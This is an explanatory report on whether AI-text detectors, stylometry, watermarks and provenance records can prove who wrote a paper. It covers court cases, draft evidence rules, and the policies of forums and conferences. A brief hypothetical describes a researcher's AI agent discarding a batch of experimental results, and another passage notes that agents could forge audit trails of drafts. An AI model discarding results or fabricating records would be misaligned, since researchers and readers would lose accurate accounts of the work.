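The numbers are also hard to obtain, because someone has to decide which writers are comparable and collect enough of their work. The linguist Shunichi Ishihara has shown how to calculate likelihood ratios for written texts from sequences of words or characters. But when Grant reviewed the field in 2022, he found no report of a linguist using such a ratio in a real case about a written text.

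## Would AI-text detection meet the courts' standard?

A good commercial detector could probably meet the standard for a narrow claim, such as that AI was involved in writing a long passage. A watermark test would be less likely to meet it, at least until outsiders can measure how often the test errs. These are predictions, because two prominent American cases about students accused of using AI did not settle how accurate detectors are.

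### Two students accused of using AI

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay he had worked on with a university tutor. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin's detector. According to the professor's report, Newby said he had used the writing assistant Grammarly but AI had not written the essay. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. Adelphi found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

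In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding against Newby and ordered Adelphi to expunge it. The day after the finding, the professor had emailed Newby that he had expected the academic integrity office to make its own decision, and that its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. Marber held that this email undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also given Newby no chance to have an adviser, ignored his two detector results, and let the same official issue the finding and decide the appeal.

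Marber had to decide only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules, and did not rule on which of the three detectors was right. The decision contains no finding that Newby had not used AI to cheat, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported one. LCW's commentary, *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, draws a procedural lesson from the case, that someone uninvolved in the original decision should hear the appeal.

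In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an exam that banned AI. The four faculty members who graded it suspected that he had used AI, and one of them put the questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to his. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response. After a formal hearing, a panel unanimously concluded that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him.

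*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the university panel in Yang's case did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's work and inconsistencies in his testimony. Yang objected that the university had admitted an AI-probability score and other evidence he considered unreliable. The Minnesota Court of Appeals held in February 2026 that admitting this evidence broke none of the university's procedures and that substantial evidence supported the panel's decision.

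A federal judge had already dismissed a separate lawsuit by Yang in October 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, Yang had received due process because he had detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and a chance to appeal. Steptoe also reports that a professor had found the exam answers inconsistent with Yang's earlier writing style. A judge applying *Daubert* would have wanted to know how often such informal stylometric comparisons are wrong. Neither court had to ask, because both were reviewing a university's decision rather than admitting expert evidence at a trial.

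A university that disciplined an alignment researcher over a Pangram score would probably face the same questions about whether it had followed its rules and considered her evidence. The *Newby* ruling would be less useful to an author whose paper a conference had rejected, because Adelphi had promised its students a meaningful appeal, while the NeurIPS chairs had offered authors no normal right of appeal.

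### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Suppose an editor testifies in a federal trial that she pasted a paper into a detector and got a score of 100%. If an expert witness had relied on that score, Rule 702 would require the side calling the expert to show that the detector was reliable. But the editor isn't an expert, and she is only reporting what the software displayed.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) illustrates this gap with a facial recognition result offered by a witness who merely "pressed the button". The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), where he says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

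The advisory committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" covered too much. Others feared the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without an expert.

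People also disagreed about whether the problem had arisen yet. One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). A federal public defender told the committee in May that her colleagues were already seeing AI evidence of this kind. Both could be right, because a search of the case law would miss evidence that a judge let in without writing an opinion. The Justice Department preferred no new rule, arguing that judges can already demand an expert.

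On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to proceed with the rule for now. It preferred a redraft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. Under the redraft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produces reliable results. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Either way, the editor could no longer just report her detector's score.

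The redraft would need a new round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium to ask technical experts and litigators whether a rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In Canada, Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules and expected to have a text in November.

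American federal judges therefore still have to use Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors. The committee's draft note to Rule 707 has no legal force, but its questions about AI evidence suggest how a careful judge might apply those factors to a detector.

### Testing, publication and access

A judge would want to know whether anyone has tested the method. Outside researchers can test a commercial detector without knowing how its model works, by giving it texts of known origin. Epoch AI, Karr and colleagues, and others have tested Pangram this way.

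Secrecy also prevents an expert from explaining why a detector flagged a particular paper. Publishing the model might not help much, since a neural network's decision can be hard to explain even with full access. Under the draft note, judges should reject most processes that nobody can explain, but an expert could overcome the objection by describing how the system was trained and showing through validation studies that it rarely errs. Pangram's published test results would then matter more than its secrecy.

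Those results apply to particular detector versions. Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026, and a company may have updated its model by the time it flags a paper in November. If the company later retires the November version, the author's expert can't repeat the test. Under the draft note, it matters what records a system keeps and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. A conference that expects a dispute should at least save the exact text it submitted, the detector's version and settings, and the score for each window.

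Stylometry is easier to check because an opposing expert with the same texts and word list can repeat a Delta calculation and get the same answer. An analyst who instead uses a language model such as Claude Fable 5.2 to name the author loses this advantage, because the model is as opaque as a detector and its maker may withdraw it.

Dathathri and colleagues published SynthID-Text's watermarking method in *Nature*, and an expert could explain its tournament to a jury without revealing the key. That paper doesn't establish how well Anthropic's own detector works, because Anthropic chose the detector's settings and threshold. The detector also isn't public. Anthropic decides who may use it, and one question in the draft note is whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system.

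A judge could reduce the problem by having the company test the disputed paper among unlabelled control texts that both sides chose. The company wouldn't have to disclose its key, and its staff wouldn't know which text was in dispute. This would be especially useful if the company employed one of the authors or competed with their employer.

Someone would still have to answer questions about the result. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the October symposium to consider whether a trial can properly test AI evidence if no expert is available for cross-examination. For a watermark, the obvious expert is an engineer from the AI company that used it. An independent expert without the key could explain the method but could not vouch for how the company had applied it.

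### Error rates

Which of a detector's error rates matters depends on how the accused author says she wrote the text. If Pangram flags a researcher's abstract and she says she used no AI, the relevant rate is how often Pangram flags abstracts that people wrote unaided. In Karr and colleagues' study, it flagged 97% of the model-written abstracts and none of the 306 older human-written ones, so its false positive rate on unaided abstracts is probably below 1%. A model-written abstract is therefore roughly 100 times as likely to be flagged as one she wrote herself.

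Now suppose she says she wrote the abstract and had a model polish it. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the human-written abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model polish. The likelihood ratio falls to between 1.2 (97/80) and 1.5 (97/64).

| The author's account | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability that a model wrote the abstract, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| She used no AI | About 100 | About 99% |
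| A model polished her draft | 1.2 to 1.5 | 55% to 60% |

In the second case, an expert who told the jury only that the detector has a false positive rate below 1% would seriously mislead them. A university panel could be misled in the same way. It usually has to decide only what is more likely than not, so 60% might seem enough, although almost all of that figure comes from the 50% the panel started with.

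The ratio of 100 also has a weakness, because the human abstracts predate ChatGPT. The draft note would have judges ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. A more relevant test would use recent abstracts that alignment researchers wrote under supervision, without AI.

An analyst using stylometry has to measure its error rate on the actual candidate authors. If two co-authors have each published ten solo posts, the analyst can hide the name on each post in turn and check whether the method attributes it correctly. Even a perfect score on all 20 posts would be limited evidence of accuracy, because a method that errs 14% of the time would achieve it about 5% of the time.

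Claude's watermark would be unusually easy to validate on recent writing, because no text from before August 2026 carries it. Anthropic, or a researcher with access, could run the watermark detector on thousands of alignment papers from 2025 and know that every positive was false. If none of 3,000 papers tested positive, the false positive rate would probably be below 0.1%. Pangram's makers can't use those papers in the same way, because nobody knows which of them a model helped to write.

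Without such a test, a judge would have little basis for applying a company's stated error rate to an alignment paper, because a detector calibrated on web pages did badly on Dao and colleagues' Python programs.

### Standards and acceptance

Newby's essay received one score of 100% and two of 0%. Without error rates for each detector, the scores alone don't show which was right. Accusers and authors can both exploit such disagreement by trying several detectors and reporting only the result they like. If a university tried four independent detectors that each wrongly flagged 2% of human essays, about 8% of innocent students would get at least one flag.

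The NeurIPS window tests showed that an expert has similar freedom in choosing settings. An expert who chose the window size after seeing the scores could make many papers look either mostly human or almost entirely machine-written. The NeurIPS chairs set and published their thresholds, but one conference's rules don't bind an expert in court.

Grant's division of labour for authorship analysis would work here too. A case manager would remove quotations and code from the disputed paper and mix the paper with controls. An analyst who didn't know which paper was in dispute would then run the detector with settings fixed in advance. This would add little time to a test, since detectors take only seconds to run.

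General acceptance would probably be the hardest factor for detectors to satisfy. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a reason to follow up with the student, not as proof of cheating. It notes that a leading AI company withdrew its own detector as inaccurate, and cites the 2023 study in which detectors misclassified essays by non-native speakers. Those failures are weak evidence about Pangram in 2026, but they have shaped the reputation of detectors in general. A judge would also have to decide whose acceptance counts, since the machine-learning researchers who run conferences may trust Pangram more than forensic linguists do.

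General acceptance matters most in states that still use *Frye*, where it is the whole test. New York is one of them, so a detector score that was enough to start the proceedings against Newby might be inadmissible at a trial there. Function-word stylometry has a longer record than detectors, with six decades of published research. Large companies and European regulators back watermarks as a way of labelling AI text, but that is a less demanding use than proving a charge against a particular author.

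### What the evidence could prove about an alignment paper

A judge can admit part of such evidence and exclude the rest. The compromise in *Van Wyk* would be easy to apply to detectors. An expert could tell the jury that Pangram flagged 70 of a paper's 80 windows and how often it flags that many in comparable human papers, but could not say that a model wrote the paper.

| Evidence | Claim it could support | Claim it could not support |
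|---|---|---|
| A detector flags most of a long paper | The authors did not write it without AI | A model drafted the paper, rather than polishing or translating it |
| One co-author's style matches a long, lightly edited section | She probably drafted the section | She had the idea or ran the experiments |
| A company's watermark test is positive | That company's model chose many of the words | Nobody checked the claims |
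| A detector or watermark test is negative | Very little, if the authors could have reworded the text | No model was involved |

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. If a colleague accuses an author of inventing the refusal rates in a paper about chatbot safety, a detector's flag is almost irrelevant, because a model can write up real experiments and a person can invent numbers without using a model. The experiment logs, the code and an attempt to repeat the tests would be much better evidence. A flag also can't establish plagiarism, since it doesn't identify a text the author copied.

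A flag is more useful if the charge is that the author lied about using AI. If she signed a statement that no model had written or edited any of the text, polishing by a model is no longer an innocent explanation for the flag, and the ratio of about 100 applies. If she stated only that she had "used AI to improve readability", a flag would barely count against her.

When two researchers each claim to have had an idea first, writing style can't settle the dispute, because the person who drafted the text may have got the idea from someone else. But a watermark can expose a false date. Suppose one researcher produces a draft that she says she wrote in March 2026, and Anthropic's detector finds Claude's watermark in it. Unless the detection is a false positive, Claude must have generated some of the wording in August or later. This would show that the file is not the March version, but not that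 she stole the idea, since she might have had Claude tidy up a genuine March draft.

Her rival could use the result to challenge the draft's authenticity. At present she would need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the draft genuine, and her own testimony might be enough. The advisory committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence, including text, that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. Under that rule, if her rival produced enough evidence of fabrication, she would have to persuade the judge that the document was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not proposed the rule, partly because only 15 of 931 federal judges in a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. If judges adopted the higher standard, her own testimony would probably not be enough, and she would need an earlier copy of the file or an email she had sent in March.

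## Can authors and venues record provenance as they write?

Authors can record how they wrote a paper far more fully than any test can reconstruct it afterwards. But a venue that relies on such a record has to trust whoever kept it, and most authors who use a model don't declare it.

### Declarations

The easiest record to make is a sentence in which authors say how they used AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compares what journals ask for with what authors write. In January 2025, 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned AI, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a disclosure in the methods section or acknowledgments, and found one in only 76 papers, or about 0.1%.

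The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By one word-frequency estimate, the machine-written share was then about 40 times the disclosure rate, which would be roughly 17%.

That gap doesn't measure dishonesty, because some venues exempt routine language editing, as Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) point out in *greCAPTCHA*, and He and Bu's estimate can't separate polishing from drafting. A few journals also collect the declaration in a cover letter or submission form, where He and Bu's search would have missed it. Other authors probably did break a rule, perhaps because they feared that admitting AI use would make reviewers doubt their originality.

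The policies seem to have made little difference. Machine-written text grew about equally fast in journals with and without them. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) takes the results to suggest that authors are ignoring the rules. That is hard to establish, because He and Bu didn't know when each policy began, and some authors may have submitted their papers before their journal had one.

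The EA Forum (2026) first required authors to say at the top of a post if a model had written part of it, but the disclosures were unreliable. Some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added a disclosure anyway. Others began low-effort machine-written posts by claiming that they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. The moderators were already using Pangram to decide who should have disclosed. On July 3, 2026, they dropped the requirement and began labelling posts themselves.

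### Two forums, two definitions

The EA Forum now runs Pangram on every post and gives it one of three labels ("Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written") or none. The moderators chose broad bands so that the labels wouldn't depend on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine text go unlabelled. Comments and short posts get no labels. Authors can dispute a label, and can see it in advance by saving a draft. These options are fair to authors whom Pangram has wrongly flagged, but previewing also lets others reword a machine-written post until the label disappears.

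LessWrong defines model output as text that a model wrote, text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited, and text that a model wrote and a person edited. Authors must put all of it in a marked block that names the model. Code is exempt, as are light edits by a model and human prose based on a model's research. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its own detector. Automatic rejection now applies to established users too, and the moderators admit they had enforced the previous rule "very inconsistently" with them.

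| How the author worked | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model did the research and the author wrote every word | No label, unless Pangram errs | No block |
| The author dictated the post and a model lightly tidied the transcript | Depends on the score | No block |
| The author wrote a draft and a model rewrote whole paragraphs | Depends on the score | Block |
| A model wrote a draft and the author edited it | Depends on the score | Block |

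Some people who write about AI safety objected to LessWrong's rule. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the audio and samples of his writing, and edits the result. By his reading, the rule would have covered four of his widely read posts on interpretability. He said he would have broken the rule or posted elsewhere rather than label them. Another author was two-thirds of the way through a long series written in much the same way.

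The moderators replied that they didn't count transcription followed by light editing, and that all four of Nanda's posts scored 0.0 on their detector. Nanda suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a text as if they had written every word. One moderator said this was roughly the real standard, but that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it, including many with high standing on the site. Before publishing a heavily edited post, authors can ask the moderators to check it and allow them to omit the block.

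In practice, the detector and the moderators' judgement matter more than the definition. An author who reworks a model's draft until the detector scores it zero has broken the rule as written, but nobody is likely to notice, so the blocks mostly record what authors volunteer.

Some users objected that good writing done with a model rarely divides into human and machine blocks. LessWrong's answer is to put the whole passage in a block labelled "LLM+Human", but readers learn little from that label about who did what. Several readers also failed to notice the blocks, which differ from ordinary text mainly in their font. The moderators meant the blocks to be subtle, and are considering ways to show the prompt and how much a person changed the output.

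Commenters on the EA Forum argued about whether wording is the right thing to label. One pointed out that an author could adopt a model's faulty reasoning, put it in their own words and get no label. Another compared models to junior researchers who write up a busy senior colleague's spoken ideas, and asked why only the model's help should need disclosing. A third replied that readers can judge an argument for themselves, but can't tell from the page whether they are talking to a person.

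Neither forum's system records who did the research. LessWrong comes closest with its rule for AI agents. An agent may post only with a human who has put substantial thought into the text and vouches for it, except in rare cases where the agent has important information to reveal. LessWrong requires the main author to be an existing human account.

### The audit trail that NeurIPS asked for

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track wanted evidence of how the text had developed. They gave the authors of 123 papers until June 15, 2026 to send a link to an online version history, with three versions marked:

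- the paper before AI, with its substantive content already in place
- the paper immediately after the most substantial AI edits
- the paper as submitted.

The authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no substantive content, and to show through their own later edits that they had checked the result. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence.

Comparing a paper's drafts can show whether a model added to the argument or only reworded it, which no test of the final text can do. For example, the first draft of a position paper arguing that AI companies should publish all their safety evaluations might be rough notes with three objections and a reply to each. If the second draft has smooth prose and a fourth objection, the authors would have to explain where that objection came from. A detector would only flag the prose around it.

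But it can't show who wrote the first version. The authors might have asked a chatbot for an argument and typed it in as rough notes. The later human edits are also limited evidence of checking, since someone can change fifty sentences without verifying any claims.

Forging an audit trail was fairly difficult in 2026 because the authors didn't learn what evidence they needed until after they had submitted. Online editors usually date each version on their own servers, so drafts invented in June would carry June dates. Files on an author's own computer are weaker evidence because the owner can change their dates. The chairs expect audit trails to become the default, and authors who know this in advance can prepare false ones. An agent could write clumsy notes, expand them into a draft with a few mistakes, and correct the mistakes over the following weeks. LessWrong's editor already lets agents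 write directly into a draft, so a person wouldn't have to type the text.

A trail of drafts is weaker evidence of honesty when it is easier to fake, as some invented numbers show. If 70% of honest authors can produce a complete trail and 20% of dishonest ones can fake it, an honest author is 3.5 times as likely to have one. Seeing a trail would then raise a 50% belief that the author is honest to 78%. If agents let 60% of dishonest authors fake a trail, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and the belief rises only to 54%. In both cases, honest authors who kept no drafts are at a disadvantage.

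Payan and colleagues note that provenance trails take time to keep and to inspect. Spending an hour on each of 123 trails would take the chairs about three working weeks. An hour for each of the roughly 40,000 papers that arXiv receives in a month would require about 250 full-time staff. Trails are therefore practical for disputes, but not for screening every paper.

NeurIPS didn't offer this option for the papers it rejected outright. An author who had truthfully denied using AI and had drafts to support that denial had no normal way to submit them.

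It is unclear how the appeals ended. Posts on the NeurIPS blog from September to November 2026 don't report how many of the 123 authors sent a trail or how many of those the chairs accepted, so we can't tell whether most accused authors had kept adequate records.

### Signed histories and file credentials

A signed edit history makes a record harder to alter later. Each time the author saves, the editing software computes a hash from the new version and the previous hash. A hash is a short code that changes if the text does. The software then signs the hash with a private key. If an author rewrote a March draft in June, every hash from that draft onward would change and the old signatures would no longer match.

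The software can also send each hash to an independent timestamping service. The service never receives the text, but can later confirm that a file with that hash existed by a certain date. A researcher accused of backdating a draft could use this confirmation to answer the charge with almost no loss of privacy.

A signature can't show where the words came from before they reached the editor. If 900 words appear at once, the author may have pasted them from a chatbot or from her own notes. If they appear one letter at a time, she may be composing them or copying them from a chatbot on her phone. An author who dictates would leave a history full of large pastes even if nearly all the wording were his own.

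Recording every keystroke and pause would make forgery harder, but it would also reveal the author's working hours, deleted remarks and abandoned ideas. Some authors would reasonably refuse, particularly if their employer or a rival might see the file. They could instead sign the full history and disclose only the parts needed in a dispute, though an investigator would have to consider why they chose those parts.

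The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching signed records to files. These records can show which program created a document and what later programs did to it. A PDF can carry such a record, but the record is lost if someone copies the text into a LessWrong post. It would also rarely survive on arXiv, which normally asks for a paper's LaTeX source and produces its own PDF.

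Readers cannot tell who wrote a paper from a missing credential. A valid credential shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record covers only work done in software that attaches credentials. If an author drafts in a chatbot that attaches none and pastes the text into a word processor that does, the record begins with the paste.

### Providers' logs and agents' transcripts

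The EU's Code of Practice lets AI companies decide whether to log the text their models generate. If a company kept a log, investigators could search it for passages from a disputed paper, including proofs and reference lists that carry little or no watermark.

If the company also kept the prompts, a search could distinguish text Claude edited from text it drafted. For example, it might find that Claude produced a paper's abstract on April 3, just after the author pasted in an almost identical abstract and asked Claude to correct the grammar. Without the prompt, the match would suggest that Claude wrote the abstract.

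The drawback of a log is that a company would hold a searchable archive of unpublished research. The NeurIPS chairs avoided this problem by making sure that Pangram would retain none of the confidential papers they sent it. Safety researchers have particular reason to worry, since their drafts may criticise the company that stores them or describe undisclosed ways to make a model misbehave.

A company could reduce the risk by storing only hashes of short passages. An investigator could then look for exact matches without making the archive readable, but an author could avoid a match by changing one word in each passage. Searching by meaning would catch such changes, but it requires the company to keep more information and produces more false matches, because people who ask similar questions get similar answers. Neither kind of search covers text generated by an open-weight model on the author's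 own computer.

Authors could instead publish the transcripts themselves. A transcript of an agent's work contains the agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the results and often its stated reasons. In the imagined case at the start, where a researcher's agent discarded a batch of results, the transcript would show when the agent discarded them and what reason it gave. Transcripts are the only records discussed here that document the research as well as the prose. LessWrong's older policy let authors attach a labelled AI transcript in a collapsible section without tidying it, if the post made sense without the transcript.

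A transcript can mislead by omission. If the researcher ran the agent five times and published only the run with the clearest result, readers would get the wrong impression even though every line was genuine. A signature from the company that ran the model could stop her from editing a transcript, but it couldn't reveal the other four runs unless the company disclosed them.

Long transcripts are also hard to use. An agent that works for several days can produce far more text than a reviewer will read, and a reviewer who has another model summarise it must then trust the summary. Before publishing, authors would also need to remove passwords, personal data and any prompts that could help someone misuse a model, and each deletion would make the record harder to check.

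### Asking the authors

Venues can avoid tracing a text's origin by holding its authors responsible for it. arXiv holds everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced, and temporarily bans authors who submit unchecked model output. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the bibliography, whether a person or a model made it up.

Signing a paper doesn't show that the author could defend it, though. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, a joint editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), picked ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to discuss them. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the appointment, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report. For three of the other seven papers, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such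 as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. TMLR says that most could not answer basic or technical questions, and all ten papers were rejected. Since Shah chose from the weakest submissions, the results don't show how common such authors are at TMLR.

*greCAPTCHA*, by Shah and co-authors, introduces an automated version. An author uploads a paper and describes their contribution, and GPT-5.6 Sol writes the questions. For some, the author picks out the correct version of a detail in the paper. For others, the author gives the reason for an unexplained choice, explains a background concept, or describes a situation in which the method would fail.

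Payan and colleagues tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar one. Their results imply that a randomly chosen score on someone's own paper would beat a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Participants thought that probing questions about minor details were the best test, because an outsider can often guess a paper's motivation. They also wanted the grader to be more flexible about correct but unexpected answers.

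That study compared authors with strangers and didn't include people who had an agent write a paper and then studied it for an evening. Such a person might pass the exam, and might understand the paper well enough to take responsibility for it. The exam is meant to measure that understanding, so passing would not necessarily be cheating. But Payan and colleagues stress that an author who is able to check a paper may not have done so, and that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate data. They also say that a venue shouldn't treat a poor score as proof of a violation.

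For some submissions, TMLR will require authors to take this test before review from January 2027, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). Every author will also have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits their wider research. A model could write that explanation in seconds, so the test is more useful. The researcher whose agent discarded some results would have trouble with a test question about why it did so.

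### Quotas and named authors

TMLR has also limited how much each person can submit, after its single-author submissions grew 13-fold in a year. Its rule belongs to a family described in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026). Every author has a budget, and each paper uses up part of the budget of everyone who signs it. In one example, each author has a budget of 2 and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them:

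0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*)

| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Total cost | Papers each author can submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 2.47 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 4.07 | 4 |

Two people who work separately can submit four papers between them, but only two if they put both names on every paper, so they gain nothing by trading authorships. The rule is weaker against someone who recruits people with no papers of their own. With four such names on every submission, one prolific author could submit four papers instead of two.

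TMLR limits someone who always works alone to two papers a year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors to nine. Active reviewers and editors may submit twice as many. If the person who was first author on six papers at the interpretability workshop had worked alone, they could have submitted only two of them to TMLR. The quota applies equally to six careless papers and six good ones that someone finished quickly with an agent's help.

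The Association for Computational Linguistics ties submissions to reviewing instead. It received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October, requires each paper to come with a qualified reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity. This protects reviewers but is hard on newcomers, and AI safety has many. A limit at one venue may also just send papers elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that even arXiv's cap of two papers per author a month hasn't yet reduced its total.

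Venues can also discourage careless submissions by revealing who wrote the papers they reject. Most venues name authors only on accepted papers, so a bad submission does almost no harm to its author's reputation. After making its decisions, ICLR publishes every submission with its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn papers. The chairs of the interpretability workshop suggest that other venues do the same, and perhaps also publish detector scores and warnings about suspicious references. Publishing scores would be riskier than publishing names, because a false flag would stay on an author's public record permanently.

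Authors might care, since nearly all of those the workshop chairs asked refused permission to publish their heavily flagged abstracts. But ICLR already names its authors and still receives heavily machine-written papers, though it might receive more if it didn't name them. Naming probably has the most effect on people with a reputation in the field, and the least on newcomers who expect to submit only once or can use a different name next time.

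## Does it matter who wrote a text if its claims can be checked?

Who wrote a text matters less when readers can check more of it. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof if a computer has verified it. But much AI safety writing consists of arguments and interpretations that readers can check only in part. It then matters whether someone believes the claims, has good reason to believe them, and will take responsibility for them, though that person need not have chosen every word.

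### The argument from testimony

Philosophers use the word "testimony" broadly, for what people tell one another. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, the LessWrong user TsviBT (2025) uses it more narrowly, for a statement whose speaker believes it, vouches for it and will answer questions about it. TsviBT argues that model output has no such speaker, so people shouldn't share it as though someone had written it.

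TsviBT imagines two people who think along different lines but publish identical texts. The difference matters even though readers see only the text, because they have to decide how far to rely on it and what to ask its author, and both depend on the thinking behind it. Most claims are hard to verify, so people keep track of who has been right about what. They can't do this if authors disown their mistakes by blaming a model.

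Readers also need to trace claims to their source. In TsviBT's example, David decides that people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Suppose one such report multiplies the odds that Alice is dishonest by 4. Two independent reports would multiply them by 16, but two that come from Eve multiply them only by 4. TsviBT thinks model output consists largely of unsourced summaries of what people already say, which would make it impossible for readers to correct for a shared source.

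LessWrong's moderators drew on this argument for their 2026 rules, but they need a weaker premise. TsviBT holds that models lack the mental states that matter in communication. The moderators' reasoning requires only that the words aren't the author's, so it would apply even if models had minds. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author rereads the sentence and finds that he isn't, the post has misinformed people about his beliefs.

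One moderator's example is the phrase "I was surprised by X". If a model adds it to a draft, the post may report an experience nobody had. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Testimony* describes the philosopher Gilbert Harman's view that we accept someone's word by working out the best explanation of why they gave it, using what we know about them and the context. On this view, if a model wrote the phrase, the best explanation may be that such phrases are common in blog posts.

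Invented numbers can illustrate how much an author's editing could help. Suppose a researcher writes "I checked this by hand" in 80% of the posts where she did so and 4% of those where she didn't. The phrase is then 20 times as likely if she checked, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that she had checked should raise it to 95%. If a model drafts her posts and adds the phrase to 30% of them whether or not she checked, the phrase gives the reader no information. But if she deletes 90% of the false instances and keeps the true ones, the phrase becomes 10 times as likely if she checked, and the reader's estimate rises from 50% to 91%. If she deletes only half of the false instances, it rises to 67%. The moderator thinks that editing usually can't make such statements informative again, which in effect assumes that authors catch few of the false ones.

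### What philosophers disagree about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute over why we may believe what others tell us. Reductionists say that our justification comes from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. A reductionist could trust a model on subjects where it has a good record, much as one trusts a thermometer. Anti-reductionists say that testimony is itself a source of justification, but that this justification depends on belonging to a community whose members rely on one another for knowledge. It is less clear that a model belongs to such a community.

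TsviBT's emphasis on vouching is closest to the assurance view, which holds that a speaker gives others a reason to believe a claim by taking responsibility for its truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this view as a basis for demanding less of the hearer. A researcher could offer that assurance by taking responsibility for a model's paragraph, but a bot's anonymous post offers none.

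A speaker may not need to believe a claim to pass on knowledge of it. The Stanford encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution accurately from biology books without believing it. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge that she lacks. Some philosophers reply that the first speaker in the chain, here the biologists, must know the fact at first hand, though others dispute this. If the first group is right, a model could pass on what a researcher knows by writing up her notes. But if an agent ran the experiment and nobody looked at the results, there may be no first speaker who knew what it found.

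### The argument from content

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) states the opposing case precisely. Suppose a pavement is 90% likely to be slippery when a sprinkler is on, and the sprinkler is on for 10% of the night. If you know only that it is night, the probability of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, so knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day.

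Yudkowsky thinks arguments and experts are related in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments persuade experts, so an expert's opinion is evidence that a good argument exists. But a reader who has the full argument no longer needs that evidence:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether a model wrote the argument. This holds only if the argument is complete and the reader can follow it. Yudkowsky accepts that reliance on authority never quite disappears, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and judging a step may take intuitions from decades of experience. A commenter on the essay adds that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

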